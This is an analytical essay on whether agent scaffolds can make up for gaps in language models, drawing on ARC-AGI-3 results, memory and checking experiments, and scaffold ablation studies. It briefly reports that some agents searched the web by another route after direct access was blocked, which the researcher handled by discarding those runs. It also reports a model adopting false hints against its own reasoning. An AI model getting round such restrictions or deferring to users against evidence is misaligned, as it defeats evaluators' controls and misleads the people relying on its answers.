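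It also weakens the practical appeal of Liao and colleagues' proposal. They recommend agentic AI especially to researchers with limited resources, arguing that a well-organized team of medium-sized specialists can match an enormous model at a fraction of the cost. That may work for some tasks, but the most impressive team so far consisted of thousands of agents running on a model that only one of the richest AI companies had, and a few days' work cost millions of dollars.

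## The capabilities said to be missing, and whether a scaffold can supply them

If a team consists of copies of one model, a gap in the model may be a gap in the whole team. Critics of the route claim have a general argument along these lines:

1. General intelligence requires certain abilities, such as learning from experience.
2. Current models lack some of them.
3. A scaffold only rearranges calls to the same model.
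4. Therefore, a scaffold cannot supply what the model lacks.

A series of calls can sometimes do what a single call can't, and the conclusion also depends on assuming that it never can. A model that gets a 30-digit multiplication wrong in one attempt may get it right if the scaffold has it work through long multiplication one line at a time. So it is better to ask which missing abilities a scaffold can make up for, and how well.

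### Does general intelligence need a fixed set of abilities?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed list. It defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The ten abilities it lists are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. They come from a psychological theory based on more than a century of human test results, and each counts for 10 percent of the total score. In 2025, GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing long-term memories. Models have improved a great deal since, so the total is out of date.

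A total can also hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a system could score 90 percent and still have a form of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system could be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) adds that in people, an extreme deficiency in one ability usually impairs overall functioning. How much such a weakness lowers the total depends on the type of average used. Nine perfect scores and a zero have an ordinary mean of 90 percent but a geometric mean of zero, because the geometric mean multiplies the scores together.

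All of this takes the human mind as the model for general intelligence, but a machine might do the same work with a different mix of abilities. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by results alone, so an agent with a poor memory and an excellent filing system could qualify. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately set economic value aside and test for the underlying abilities, because a system can often pass a broad test by compensating for a weakness. In their view, an agent that compensates well for a missing ability still lacks it.

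### Four things a scaffold can do

The scaffolds of current agents do more than rearrange calls to the model. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the code of Claude Code. It ran to more than 500,000 lines, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4 percent of it was infrastructure around a simple loop.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, has argued for more than 20 years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. He told an interviewer in November 2026 that companies have been surrounding their models with ordinary programming since late 2023 and don't want to admit it. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI. He agrees that models lack important abilities, but he thinks software around them can help.

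How much ability a scaffold adds depends on what its code does, not on how much code there is. Infobae's columnist, who builds such systems for companies, writes that the model now supplies the expertise, while the scaffold manages permissions, tools and memory but contains no knowledge of the subject. There are four main possibilities for what the code does.

A scaffold can elicit an ability that the model already has. In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Chang showed leading models two examples that redefine the minus sign as addition (7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7), then gave them 8 − 3. Every model he tested answered 11 instead of 5. The models could already add, and the examples changed which operation they applied.

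A scaffold can store information without changing the model's weights. If a bookkeeper mentions that one supplier always invoices in euros, the scaffold can save this in a file and add the file to the model's input the following week.

A scaffold can replace an ability with a longer procedure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of easy questions, includes a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. If a model miscounts, the scaffold could cut the picture into pieces, run the model on each and add up the answers. This takes several model calls to do what a person does at a glance, and it goes wrong if a cut runs through a mug.

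Finally, a scaffold can carry the developer's own knowledge of the task. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype* (Narayanan and Mitchell, 2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan describes playing rock-paper-scissors with chatbots. He asked each chatbot to go first, chose the move that beat its move, and won every time. When he asked how he had won, a typical chatbot replied that he must be good at reading robot minds. A developer could fix this in a few lines of code by hiding both moves until each player has chosen. The agent would then play properly, but only because the developer understood that the moves have to be simultaneous. If the same agent had to bid in a sealed auction, where the same principle applies, someone would have to write another rule.

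A scaffold that elicits an ability the model already has does not supply a missing one, although it can show that a test underestimated the model. Knowledge the developer builds into the scaffold doesn't count either, because it covers only what the developer anticipated. Storage supplies a memory for facts, which is a real but limited ability. A procedure that costs more to run counts if it works on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks and the results justify the expense. One can test this by giving the agent a new kind of task and leaving the scaffold unchanged.

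Some cases are mixed. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples, and it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each. Combined with a neural solver, it scored 31.53 percent on a contest leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the pair did better than either alone. So ordinary code can add problem-solving ability to a network at low cost. But the search depends on pattern-matchers that its developers wrote, so part of the ability comes from the developers. They made a separate version to find equations in scientific data, which suggests that the method transfers to new fields with some help from people.

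### Remembering and learning

Hendrycks and colleagues use "long-term memory storage" to mean the ability to keep learning new information, which includes remembering facts and events and getting better at tasks. In some of their sample questions, the system must recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation, name someone it met yesterday, or format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week.

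The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell made a similar criticism in her conversation with Narayanan, saying that current systems have no memory of their own experiences, so each conversation starts from nothing unless the system can consult a lasting record. A scaffold can provide that record, for example as a text file, which stores details such as a grocery list more accurately than most people remember them.

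Hendrycks and colleagues don't think such a record solves the problem. They describe very long inputs and document search as "capability contortions," in which a system uses one strength to hide another weakness. Long inputs are expensive, can overload the model's attention, and don't extend to work that builds up over days or weeks. Document search retrieves facts without combining them into an integrated memory. Reynolds says systems use these methods to "fake persistence." That seems too harsh for the grocery list, since an agent that produces the right list a week later has kept the information as far as the shopper is concerned. The more serious limits are practical ones. The agent has to decide what to write down before it knows what will matter, and later it has to find the right note. A search for "payment doesn't match" may miss a note saying that a supplier invoices in euros.

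The difference between notes and learning is clearer over a longer period. Suppose the bookkeeper corrects an agent's expense categories 200 times in a year. With notes, the scaffold saves the corrections in a file and adds some or all of them to the model's input for every new expense. The model has to work out the pattern again each time, and may miss it if the scaffold selects the wrong corrections. If a company instead trains the model on the corrections, the pattern becomes part of the weights. The model can then apply it to new expenses without looking up past corrections, even if nobody could have stated the pattern as a rule.

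Notes also have some advantages over training. The bookkeeper can read them and delete a mistaken correction, while nobody knows how to remove one cleanly from a model's weights. Training on new material can also damage older abilities. Because many customers share one set of weights, a company would need a way to keep one client's corrections from affecting everyone else.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small module might solve this by continually adjusting the model's weights to incorporate its experiences. A scaffold could start this training automatically every night. The agent would then learn continually because the model had changed, which would support the critics' view that the model had to change, although someone working on agents might well have built the system.

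Chang takes the opposite view, that memory belongs in the software around the model. The memory he proposes records each decision with its reasons, tracks later evidence against it, and allows the system to return to an earlier state. Weights are bad at all of this. Chang is probably right about commitments and facts. Skills are harder, because a written procedure works only if the model can already carry out its steps. A model can follow a note to check the currency before comparing two amounts, but a note is unlikely to enable it to see details in a photograph that it has never been able to see.

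### Predicting what an action will do

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left Meta and founded the startup AMI Labs, thinks AI systems mainly lack a world model, a component that predicts the results of the system's actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that these models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions (*AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, The Korea Times, 2026). He said that text prediction works well for coding and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much less so. As evidence, he pointed out that no robot can do what a 10-year-old can, and that no car is fully autonomous although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours.

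This is good evidence of a gap in physical ability, but a missing world model may not explain all of it. Robots also need good hands, sensors and fast control, and people may demand a better safety record from a driverless car than from a teenager. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch from their definition of AGI, so failing to build a capable robot would not necessarily count against AGI by that definition. Their test does ask what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, and GPT-4 already had full marks for common sense in their 2025 results. But answering such questions in words is much easier than predicting how a particular bottle will fall and moving a hand in time to catch it.

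A scaffold usually substitutes for prediction by letting the agent try something and observe the result. A coding agent, for example, can make a change in a copy of a program and run the tests instead of predicting whether the change will break it. This works well in software, where trials are fast and mistakes are easy to undo. It doesn't help with actions that are hard to undo, such as mixing two chemicals or sending a letter of resignation on someone's behalf.

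The scaffold can also connect the model to a simulator. An agent might then test a bridge design under thousands of simulated loads without understanding mechanics very well. But a simulator covers only what its builders included. A trained world model of the sort AMI Labs is developing could cover more, and a scaffold could use it like any other tool. That would give the agent the missing ability, although most of the work would have gone into training another network. LeCun could be right that language models need a world model but wrong to call them a dead end, if they become one part of a larger system.

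### Easy questions and long tasks

Critics and developers acknowledge that current models are uneven. R&D World quotes Marcus's complaint that the models "do stupid things all the time," especially outside the situations they were trained on. In the same article, Brockman says AI is superhuman at many tasks but still struggles with some very basic ones that people can do.

To measure this unevenness, Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that most people can answer easily, and kept those that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries. In one, the model is shown a neon sign and has to name the color of the third letter in each word. They added close variants of these questions to make an exam of 544 prompts, in 136 families of four, and tested 18 models on it.

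*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the prompts correctly on a single try, and 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants, the five averaged only 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 92.4 percent.

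Part of the drop is arithmetic, since four independent answers that each have a 97 percent chance of being right will all be right only 89 percent of the time. The exam also overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had caused failures. And even when most people can answer a question, they may not answer it correctly every time.

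The 100 percent figure suggests that the best models have nearly all the abilities the exam tests but use them inconsistently. A scaffold could run the model several times and take the most common answer, which should remove random errors. But visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text. If a model misreads the neon sign the same way every time, the most common answer will still be wrong. Kelly and colleagues deliberately tested models without tools or scaffolds, so the exam does not show how many of these errors an agent could correct.

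Small error rates compound over a long task, as in the earlier example of a 20-step job. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success at each step completes 100 steps only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). If the scaffold adds a check after every step that catches and repairs nine errors in ten, only one step in a thousand goes wrong, and the chance of completing all 100 rises to about 90 percent.

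A checker with exactly the same blind spots as the model adds nothing. There are also intermediate cases. Suppose half the errors come from shared blind spots, and the checker repairs nine in ten of the others:

| Check after each step | Errors left per 1,000 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 10 | 37% | 0.004% |
| Repairs nine in ten errors | 1 | 90% | 37% |
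| Misses half, repairs nine in ten of the rest | 5.5 | 58% | 0.4% |
| Has all the same blind spots | 10 | 37% | 0.004% |

Even the best check in the table only delays the decline in an agent's chance of success. With a tenth as many errors, an agent can work ten times as long before that chance falls to 37 percent. Ding and Wang (2026) also say in *Grounded Scaling* that scaffolds that add memory, planning and retries can reduce this decline but not eliminate it. In their example of an agent that buys goods, the failures come from the environment, such as a website that lists products no longer in stock, so a better model would not necessarily prevent them.

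The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never retries. Real agents do retry, and their errors tend to cluster, which leaves more tasks with no errors. The calculation can therefore be too pessimistic. But an agent can retry a failed step only if it gets a signal that the step has failed.

The best checks use evidence from outside the model, such as whether a payment cleared or a program passed its tests. Ding and Wang distinguish consistency from correctness, since a system can consistently give the same wrong answer. Infobae's columnist recalls that until 2025, a model left alone for ten steps in a loop would declare a task finished without checking anything, or forget the middle of a long job. Developers corrected such failures with rules outside the model, such as one that keeps the loop running until the tests pass. That rule is crude, but it works for any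 program that has good tests. Here a scaffold comes close to supplying the missing ability, but it requires extra computing and a reliable test.

### Judging work that has no answer key

Many important tasks have no such test. A program can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a research question was worth asking. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, AI agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers.

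Reviewers also reject many papers by people, so the result would be more informative if compared with papers by human researchers who had the same time and resources. The experiment predates GPT-6 Astra, since the paper reporting it came out in July 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better models and scaffolds. Still, the experiment is a more relevant test of generality than the Navier–Stokes proof, which solved a problem that people had already stated precisely. In an open-ended project, the agents must decide what is worth doing and when the result is good enough.

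A scaffold can add a second model as a reviewer or give the first model a list of questions to answer about its own work. One part of Chang's system checks whether a claim is well defined, whether its assumptions are explicit, whether the evidence supports it, and what would prove it wrong. These questions can improve a vague argument, but an agent can't use them to find out whether a clear, well-supported argument is boring.

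Of all the proposed gaps, judgment on open-ended work is the hardest for a scaffold to fill, because every substitute needs good judgment from somewhere. A developer could add a detailed scoring guide, but then much of the judgment would be the developer's. A panel of copies of the agent could all rate the same bad idea highly. An agent can also ask a person, which is often sensible, but the person then supplies the missing judgment.

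### Is coordination itself the missing part?

Chang accepts that language models are not enough for AGI, but he thinks critics have misidentified what is missing. In his view, the models already contain a vast store of useful patterns but lack a layer to organize them. This layer would mostly be what other developers call a scaffold. It would direct the model to the relevant patterns, check that its reasoning supports its answer, record its commitments, and decide when a group of agents should answer, reconsider or refuse. On this view, building better agents is the right way to reach AGI.

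Chang describes how a prompt directs a model with a score:

S = ρ_d − d_r − γ log k

The term ρ_d is how strongly the prompt supports a particular pattern, and d_r is how unstable the model's output is after small changes. The number of examples or cues in the prompt is k, and γ sets how much they lower the score. The model follows the pattern with the highest score. In the arithmetic example, the model subtracts out of habit until the two examples give addition a higher score. According to the formula, too many examples can make things worse, because their support eventually levels off while the penalty for adding them keeps growing. Chang admits that the theory describes what models do but can't yet predict it. He also estimates support from how often a model's separate attempts agree, and they can agree on a wrong answer.

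Chang's best experimental evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. He gave models math problems with false hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, GPT-4o adopted it 4.2 percent of the time, and the more capable GPT-5.1 adopted it 11.4 percent of the time. In some of these failures, GPT-5.1 reached the right answer in its reasoning and identified the hint as wrong, but followed the hint in its final answer. Chang then added a judge that compared the reasoning with the answer, without knowing the solution, and made the model try again if the two conflicted. This reduced the rate to zero without changing the model's weights.

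This is a clear case of a scaffold eliciting an ability that a model already had, but it doesn't show that a scaffold can add one. The test also had only 100 problems, so zero failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent. The system rejected 12 percent of correct hints, and Chang doesn't report how often GPT-5.1 rejected them by itself. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from making the system more suspicious of all hints.

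Chang proposes a test of his broader theory using CausalT5k, a benchmark of questions about cause and effect. Some questions are about what the data show, and others are about what would have happened if something had been different. On a measure the paper calls Safety, leading models scored at least 96 percent on the first kind. On the second, GPT-4-Turbo scored 75 percent and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20 percent. Chang predicts that without a separate coordination layer, no model will bring this gap within 10 points through scale or better reasoning training. If one does, he says, his central claim is false. He also predicts that adding the layer to an unchanged model should close most of the gap.

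Chang's prediction is useful because it could fail, but neither outcome would settle the larger question. Developers increasingly train models to check their own work, so a new model might close the gap by learning to coordinate its own reasoning. That would refute Chang's claim that the layer must be separate, but coordination might still have been what earlier models lacked. If his prediction holds, it will show that coordination matters for one kind of reasoning, but an agent that passed the test could still be unable to learn a new skill or read a neon sign.

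Chang concedes to the critics that coordination can't supply knowledge the model never learned, physical understanding that requires experience, or competence in situations very unlike its training. He adds that coordination can be too slow for tasks that need an immediate response. He therefore disagrees with the critics mostly about how many of today's failures come from these limitations. To find out, he suggests keeping the model fixed and changing only the memory, planning, error recovery and checking around it. Failures that remained after a serious attempt to fix them this way would be evidence that the model itself has to change.

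## How much scores change when only the scaffold changes

Several groups have run the kind of experiment Chang suggests, giving one model the same tasks in different scaffolds so that any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the scaffolds. They have also run the reverse experiment, testing different models in one scaffold so that the differences come from the models.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, gives success rates for agents that fix problems in real software, both when only the scaffold changes and when only the model changes. With GPT-4o as the model, the rate was 23.2 percent in one scaffold and 38.8 percent in another, a difference of about 16 points. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 inside one scaffold raised the rate by about 24 points, from 49.0 to 73.2 percent.

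These figures don't measure what share of an agent's ability comes from its model. A scaffold that saves notes may help a great deal, but only if the model writes good ones. The gain also depends on which scaffold is used for comparison. Almost any scaffold looks impressive next to one that leaves out something essential, and this became the main dispute about ARC-AGI-3, the puzzle-game benchmark on which scaffolds have made the most difference.

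### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 small, hand-designed games on a colored grid. The player gets a few possible actions but no explanation of what they do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and a later level may add a new rule. The player therefore has to experiment, work out the rules, and remember them for the next level.

ARC Prize first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and at least two people solved each one. For every level, it took the median number of actions among the people who finished as the human baseline. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) gives the formula that turns this into a score:

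level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the player took. If the baseline is 20 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 100 percent, one who takes 40 gets 25 percent, and one who takes 200 gets 1 percent. A low total can therefore mean that the player failed most levels or that it finished them with far more actions than the baseline. A score of 100 percent is also better than ordinary human play, since OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

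Anyone can play 25 of the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize tests leading models on a separate "semi-private" set, which it shows only to the companies whose models it tests. At first it used one minimal scaffold for every model, without code or other tools. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, ARC Prize wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who build scaffolds.

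A high score from a hand-built scaffold mostly shows that its developers understood the games. In ARC Prize's test with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 with such a scaffold scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* also lists a "Human Intelligence Harness," into which the organization put as much human intelligence as it could. It scored 95.3 percent on the public games in April 2026, when leading models were still below 1 percent on the official test.

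### From under 1 percent to 99.9 percent

In early results on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 percent. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize went through 160 replays and records of the models' reasoning to find out why the scores were so low.

Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus had seen one action turn the bucket and another apply paint, but it never combined them into a plan. The models also mistook new games for ones they already knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game Breakout and wasted its moves playing it that way.

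Some models won a level without learning the game. Opus finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The next level required the player to match shapes and push them, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered. ARC Prize took this as evidence that the models did not understand what they were doing.

ARC-AGI-3 scores improved in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent and, two weeks later, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 percent. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's score to stronger logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. But OpenAI found Sol's score hard to believe, because the same model had solved longstanding problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its staff examined the scaffold and published their findings in *How enabling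 two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

The standard scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and its products use compaction instead of dropping old material.

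OpenAI kept the reasoning and added compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI did not report how much each change contributed. The company had an obvious interest in a better score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize soon got a similar result.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it in two scaffolds. The standard one let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other, called the Provider Adapter, preserved Astra's reasoning between moves and used compaction. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, with these scores and approximate costs:

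| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard scaffold | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

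The adapter scored higher and cost less at every reasoning level. On games that Astra solved both ways, it was also about 3.7 times as fast. With the standard scaffold, less reasoning usually cost more, probably because a model makes more moves when it reasons less. ARC Prize normally bases each score on a single run, so the strange dip at low effort may be chance.

The bottom row is the most puzzling. If "none" means that Astra did no private reasoning, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose by 61.5 points. The gain in that row presumably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. Ordinary memory of what happened may matter just as much as hidden reasoning, which has been the focus of most of the discussion.

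Astra's much-quoted result of beating the median human on 96 percent of levels also came from a run with the adapter. Astra used 51.7 percent fewer actions per level on average in that run. Before launching the benchmark, ARC Prize expected AI to need far more exploration than people even when it won. Instead, models tend to either fail or understand the game and play it about as efficiently as people do.

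### Did the scaffold add memory or stop taking it away?

One can read the jump from 62.7 to 99.9 percent as a success for scaffolds, because Astra's weights did not change and software that kept a better record closed nearly the whole gap. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same point as a criticism. It points out that OpenAI's customers buy a model, while a model and a scaffold together achieved the 99.9 percent.

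OpenAI's explanation supports the opposite reading, that Astra was trained to use something the standard scaffold didn't provide. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and if a notebook helped them play better, we wouldn't say it had made them intelligent.

The second reading seems more accurate about where the skill came from. The adapter contains no strategy or facts about the games, and it preserves only records of play and Astra's own output. But no test can measure Astra without a scaffold, because a model by itself can't make a second move. ARC Prize's minimal scaffold gives every model the same conditions, so it is useful for comparing them, but those conditions are no more natural than the adapter's.

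The adapter stored information and elicited an ability, two of the scaffold functions listed earlier. Even so, with its weights fixed, Astra learned the rules of an unfamiliar game and used them on the next level, which is a small case of learning from experience. The games don't show whether the same method would work over a year of bookkeeping, where compaction would have to summarize the record many times.

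Memory alone did not raise a weaker model's score to that of a stronger one. Sol scored 38.3 percent on the public games with its reasoning retained, while Astra scored 62.7 percent on the semi-private games without retained reasoning. This comparison is rough because the games differ. ARC Prize says the public games are harder, which would favor Astra, but Sol scored higher on them than on the semi-private games (13.3 percent against 7.8). When ARC Prize checks outside entries, it accepts differences of up to 15 points between the two sets. Astra's lead is 24 points, so the choice of model probably affected the scores more than memory did.

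Astra also made better use of its limited memory by inventing a compact notation for each game in its notes. For example, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms. Other lines gave the positions of controls or the direction a character was facing. ARC Prize had seen other models do this, but less precisely. The standard scaffold lets every model write such notes, and how much it helps depends on what the model writes.

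A fair comparison between models holds the scaffold fixed. Many reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, but those scores differ in both model and scaffold. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8 percent for Sol to 62.7 percent for Astra, a smaller gain but still a very large one for two models released two months apart.

ARC Prize still does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games are closed and rule-bound. It said when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not prove general intelligence. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of grid games covers few of those skills. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard scaffold, which Astra could not. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence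 to call this AGI yet," according to TNW.

Other tests from the same week support this caution. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. The model it replaced had the same score, so the jump in learning new games did not come with a similar jump in overall performance on the index.

The benchmark now barely distinguishes the best models. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100 percent for GPT-6.2, 99.1 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores probably involve each company's own memory features, since the same list gives Astra 99.95 percent.

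### Giving the agent files and code

Retaining an agent's reasoning is a modest change. Developers can also give the agent a file system and let it write and run programs. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the software developer Strands Agents did this with Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent on the official test. With a log of past moves, ordinary file tools and the ability to run code, Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts, finished every level of the 25 public games and scored 99.95 percent.

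Astra behaved similarly when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. In a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then others to handle combat, predict where patrols would go, and check its predictions against what happened. LeCun says language models lack a component that predicts the results of actions. Astra built one for itself here, although this is much easier in a game with exact rules than in a real kitchen.

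Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran a more careful set of experiments in September and October. He built an agent around OpenAI's coding tool Codex, with files and code but no strategy for any particular game. He then tried a few small changes to the agent and compared all the versions with a scaffold he had built earlier specifically for ARC-AGI-3.

His simplest change was to replace an instruction to continue until finished with one to stop and report if unsure. A script responded to each report only by reminding the agent of its goal, suggesting that it reread the task description if necessary, and telling it to continue. In another version, the script also restarted a level after the agent lost, so the agent no longer had to decide when to restart. The specialized scaffold went further by organizing the records by level and attempt and requiring the agent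 to maintain a written account of how the game worked.

These are the average scores on the public games:

| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Told to stop and report | With automatic restarts | Specialized scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
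| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 percent on the official test but as much as 52 percent with a general-purpose scaffold. Much of what had looked to ARC Prize like an inability to understand the games went away when the model could keep files and write code. Sol scored about 90 percent with such a scaffold, up from 38 percent with retained reasoning alone and above Astra's 62.7 percent on the standard scaffold. A good enough scaffold can therefore outweigh a large difference between models.

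The conditions were easier in some ways. Rodionov gave the agent a general explanation of the goal, levels and restarts, but not the rules of any game. The public games had also been online for months, so the models or scaffold designers could have learned from them. To reduce this risk, Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked direct web access. When he found that agents could still search through another route, he discarded every set of runs in which an agent had tried to do so. These differences may explain some of the gain, but they are unlikely to explain all of a rise from under 1 percent to over 50 percent.

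None of Rodionov's changes gave the agent new facts about a game. The general agent already had the rule about restarts and permission to organize its files however it liked, but it did not make the best use of them. This supports Chang's argument that models often have what they need but fail to apply it. Yet the better agents also used more computing, so part of the improvement may have come from thinking longer. For GPT-5.5 at high effort, the specialized scaffold cost almost seven times as much to run as the general agent.

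Rodionov also tested the stop-and-report instruction on other tasks, leaving the rest of the scaffold unchanged. He had developed it on ARC-AGI-3, but it also raised average scores in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths. On Terminal-Bench, which consists of practical computer tasks, its effect ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. So the benefit extends modestly beyond ARC-AGI-3.

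Practice did not always help. Before some labyrinths, Rodionov gave the agents seven tutorials with open maps, and GPT-5.5 then did worse on the scored labyrinth. At extra high effort, for example, the general agent's score fell from 63.3 to 58.4 percent. Sol improved slightly at the same effort, while its results at maximum effort were mixed. An agent can do worse even when its scaffold preserves a lesson, because the model may draw the wrong conclusion from it.

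### More parts can make an agent worse

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests whether it helps to add every available part to a scaffold. It covers five common parts: instructions to plan, access to tools, a working memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning, and a prompt to reflect after each step. Liu tried all 32 on/off combinations on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, using questions that require combining several facts.

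The agent with only tools did best. Over ten repeated runs of the most important combinations, it averaged 0.233 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how closely its answers matched the correct ones, while the agent with all five parts averaged 0.177. On school mathematics problems, the best combination was tools, step-by-step reasoning and reflection, which got 43 percent correct. Adding planning and memory reduced this to 24 percent.

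The parts also changed each other's effects. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the score when Liu added it to tools alone, but raised it when planning and reflection were already there. A developer who tests one part at a time can therefore discard something that would have helped alongside other parts. On the mathematics problems, adding parts one by one and stopping at the first one that didn't help would have left the agent at 22 percent, about half the best result.

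Liu thinks the extra instructions compete for the model's attention. Meaningless padding of similar length lowered scores far more than the real instructions did, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. But the experiment gave agents at most four steps, too few for a plan or memory to help much. Also, only agents with tools were told how to submit an answer, which put the others at an unfair disadvantage.

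These results don't conflict with those from ARC-AGI-3. Notes distract an agent that has to answer one question in four steps, but an agent needs them to learn a game over hundreds of moves.

Results from an older model show that different scaffolds can also lead one model to solve different problems. In an appendix, *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five scaffolds around GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on 300 software problems. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, while 52 were solved by all five and 184 by at least one. Hao and colleagues attribute the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed but another solved to differences between the scaffolds.

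Some of those 37 may be luck. A single scaffold given five tries at each problem would also have solved more than 147 at least once, and Hao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this test. None of the five scaffolds solved the remaining 116 problems. By Chang's standard, those failures may reflect a real gap in the model, and later models have done far better on similar tasks.

Among good scaffolds, extra refinement often makes little difference. METR, an organization that tests AI agents, measures a model's "time horizon," the length of task (in human working time) that it can complete about half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding scaffolds with METR's simpler ones. In resampled results, Claude Code beat a basic act-and-observe loop 50.7 percent of the time with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat METR's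 usual scaffold for GPT-5 only 14.5 percent of the time. Neither difference was statistically significant.

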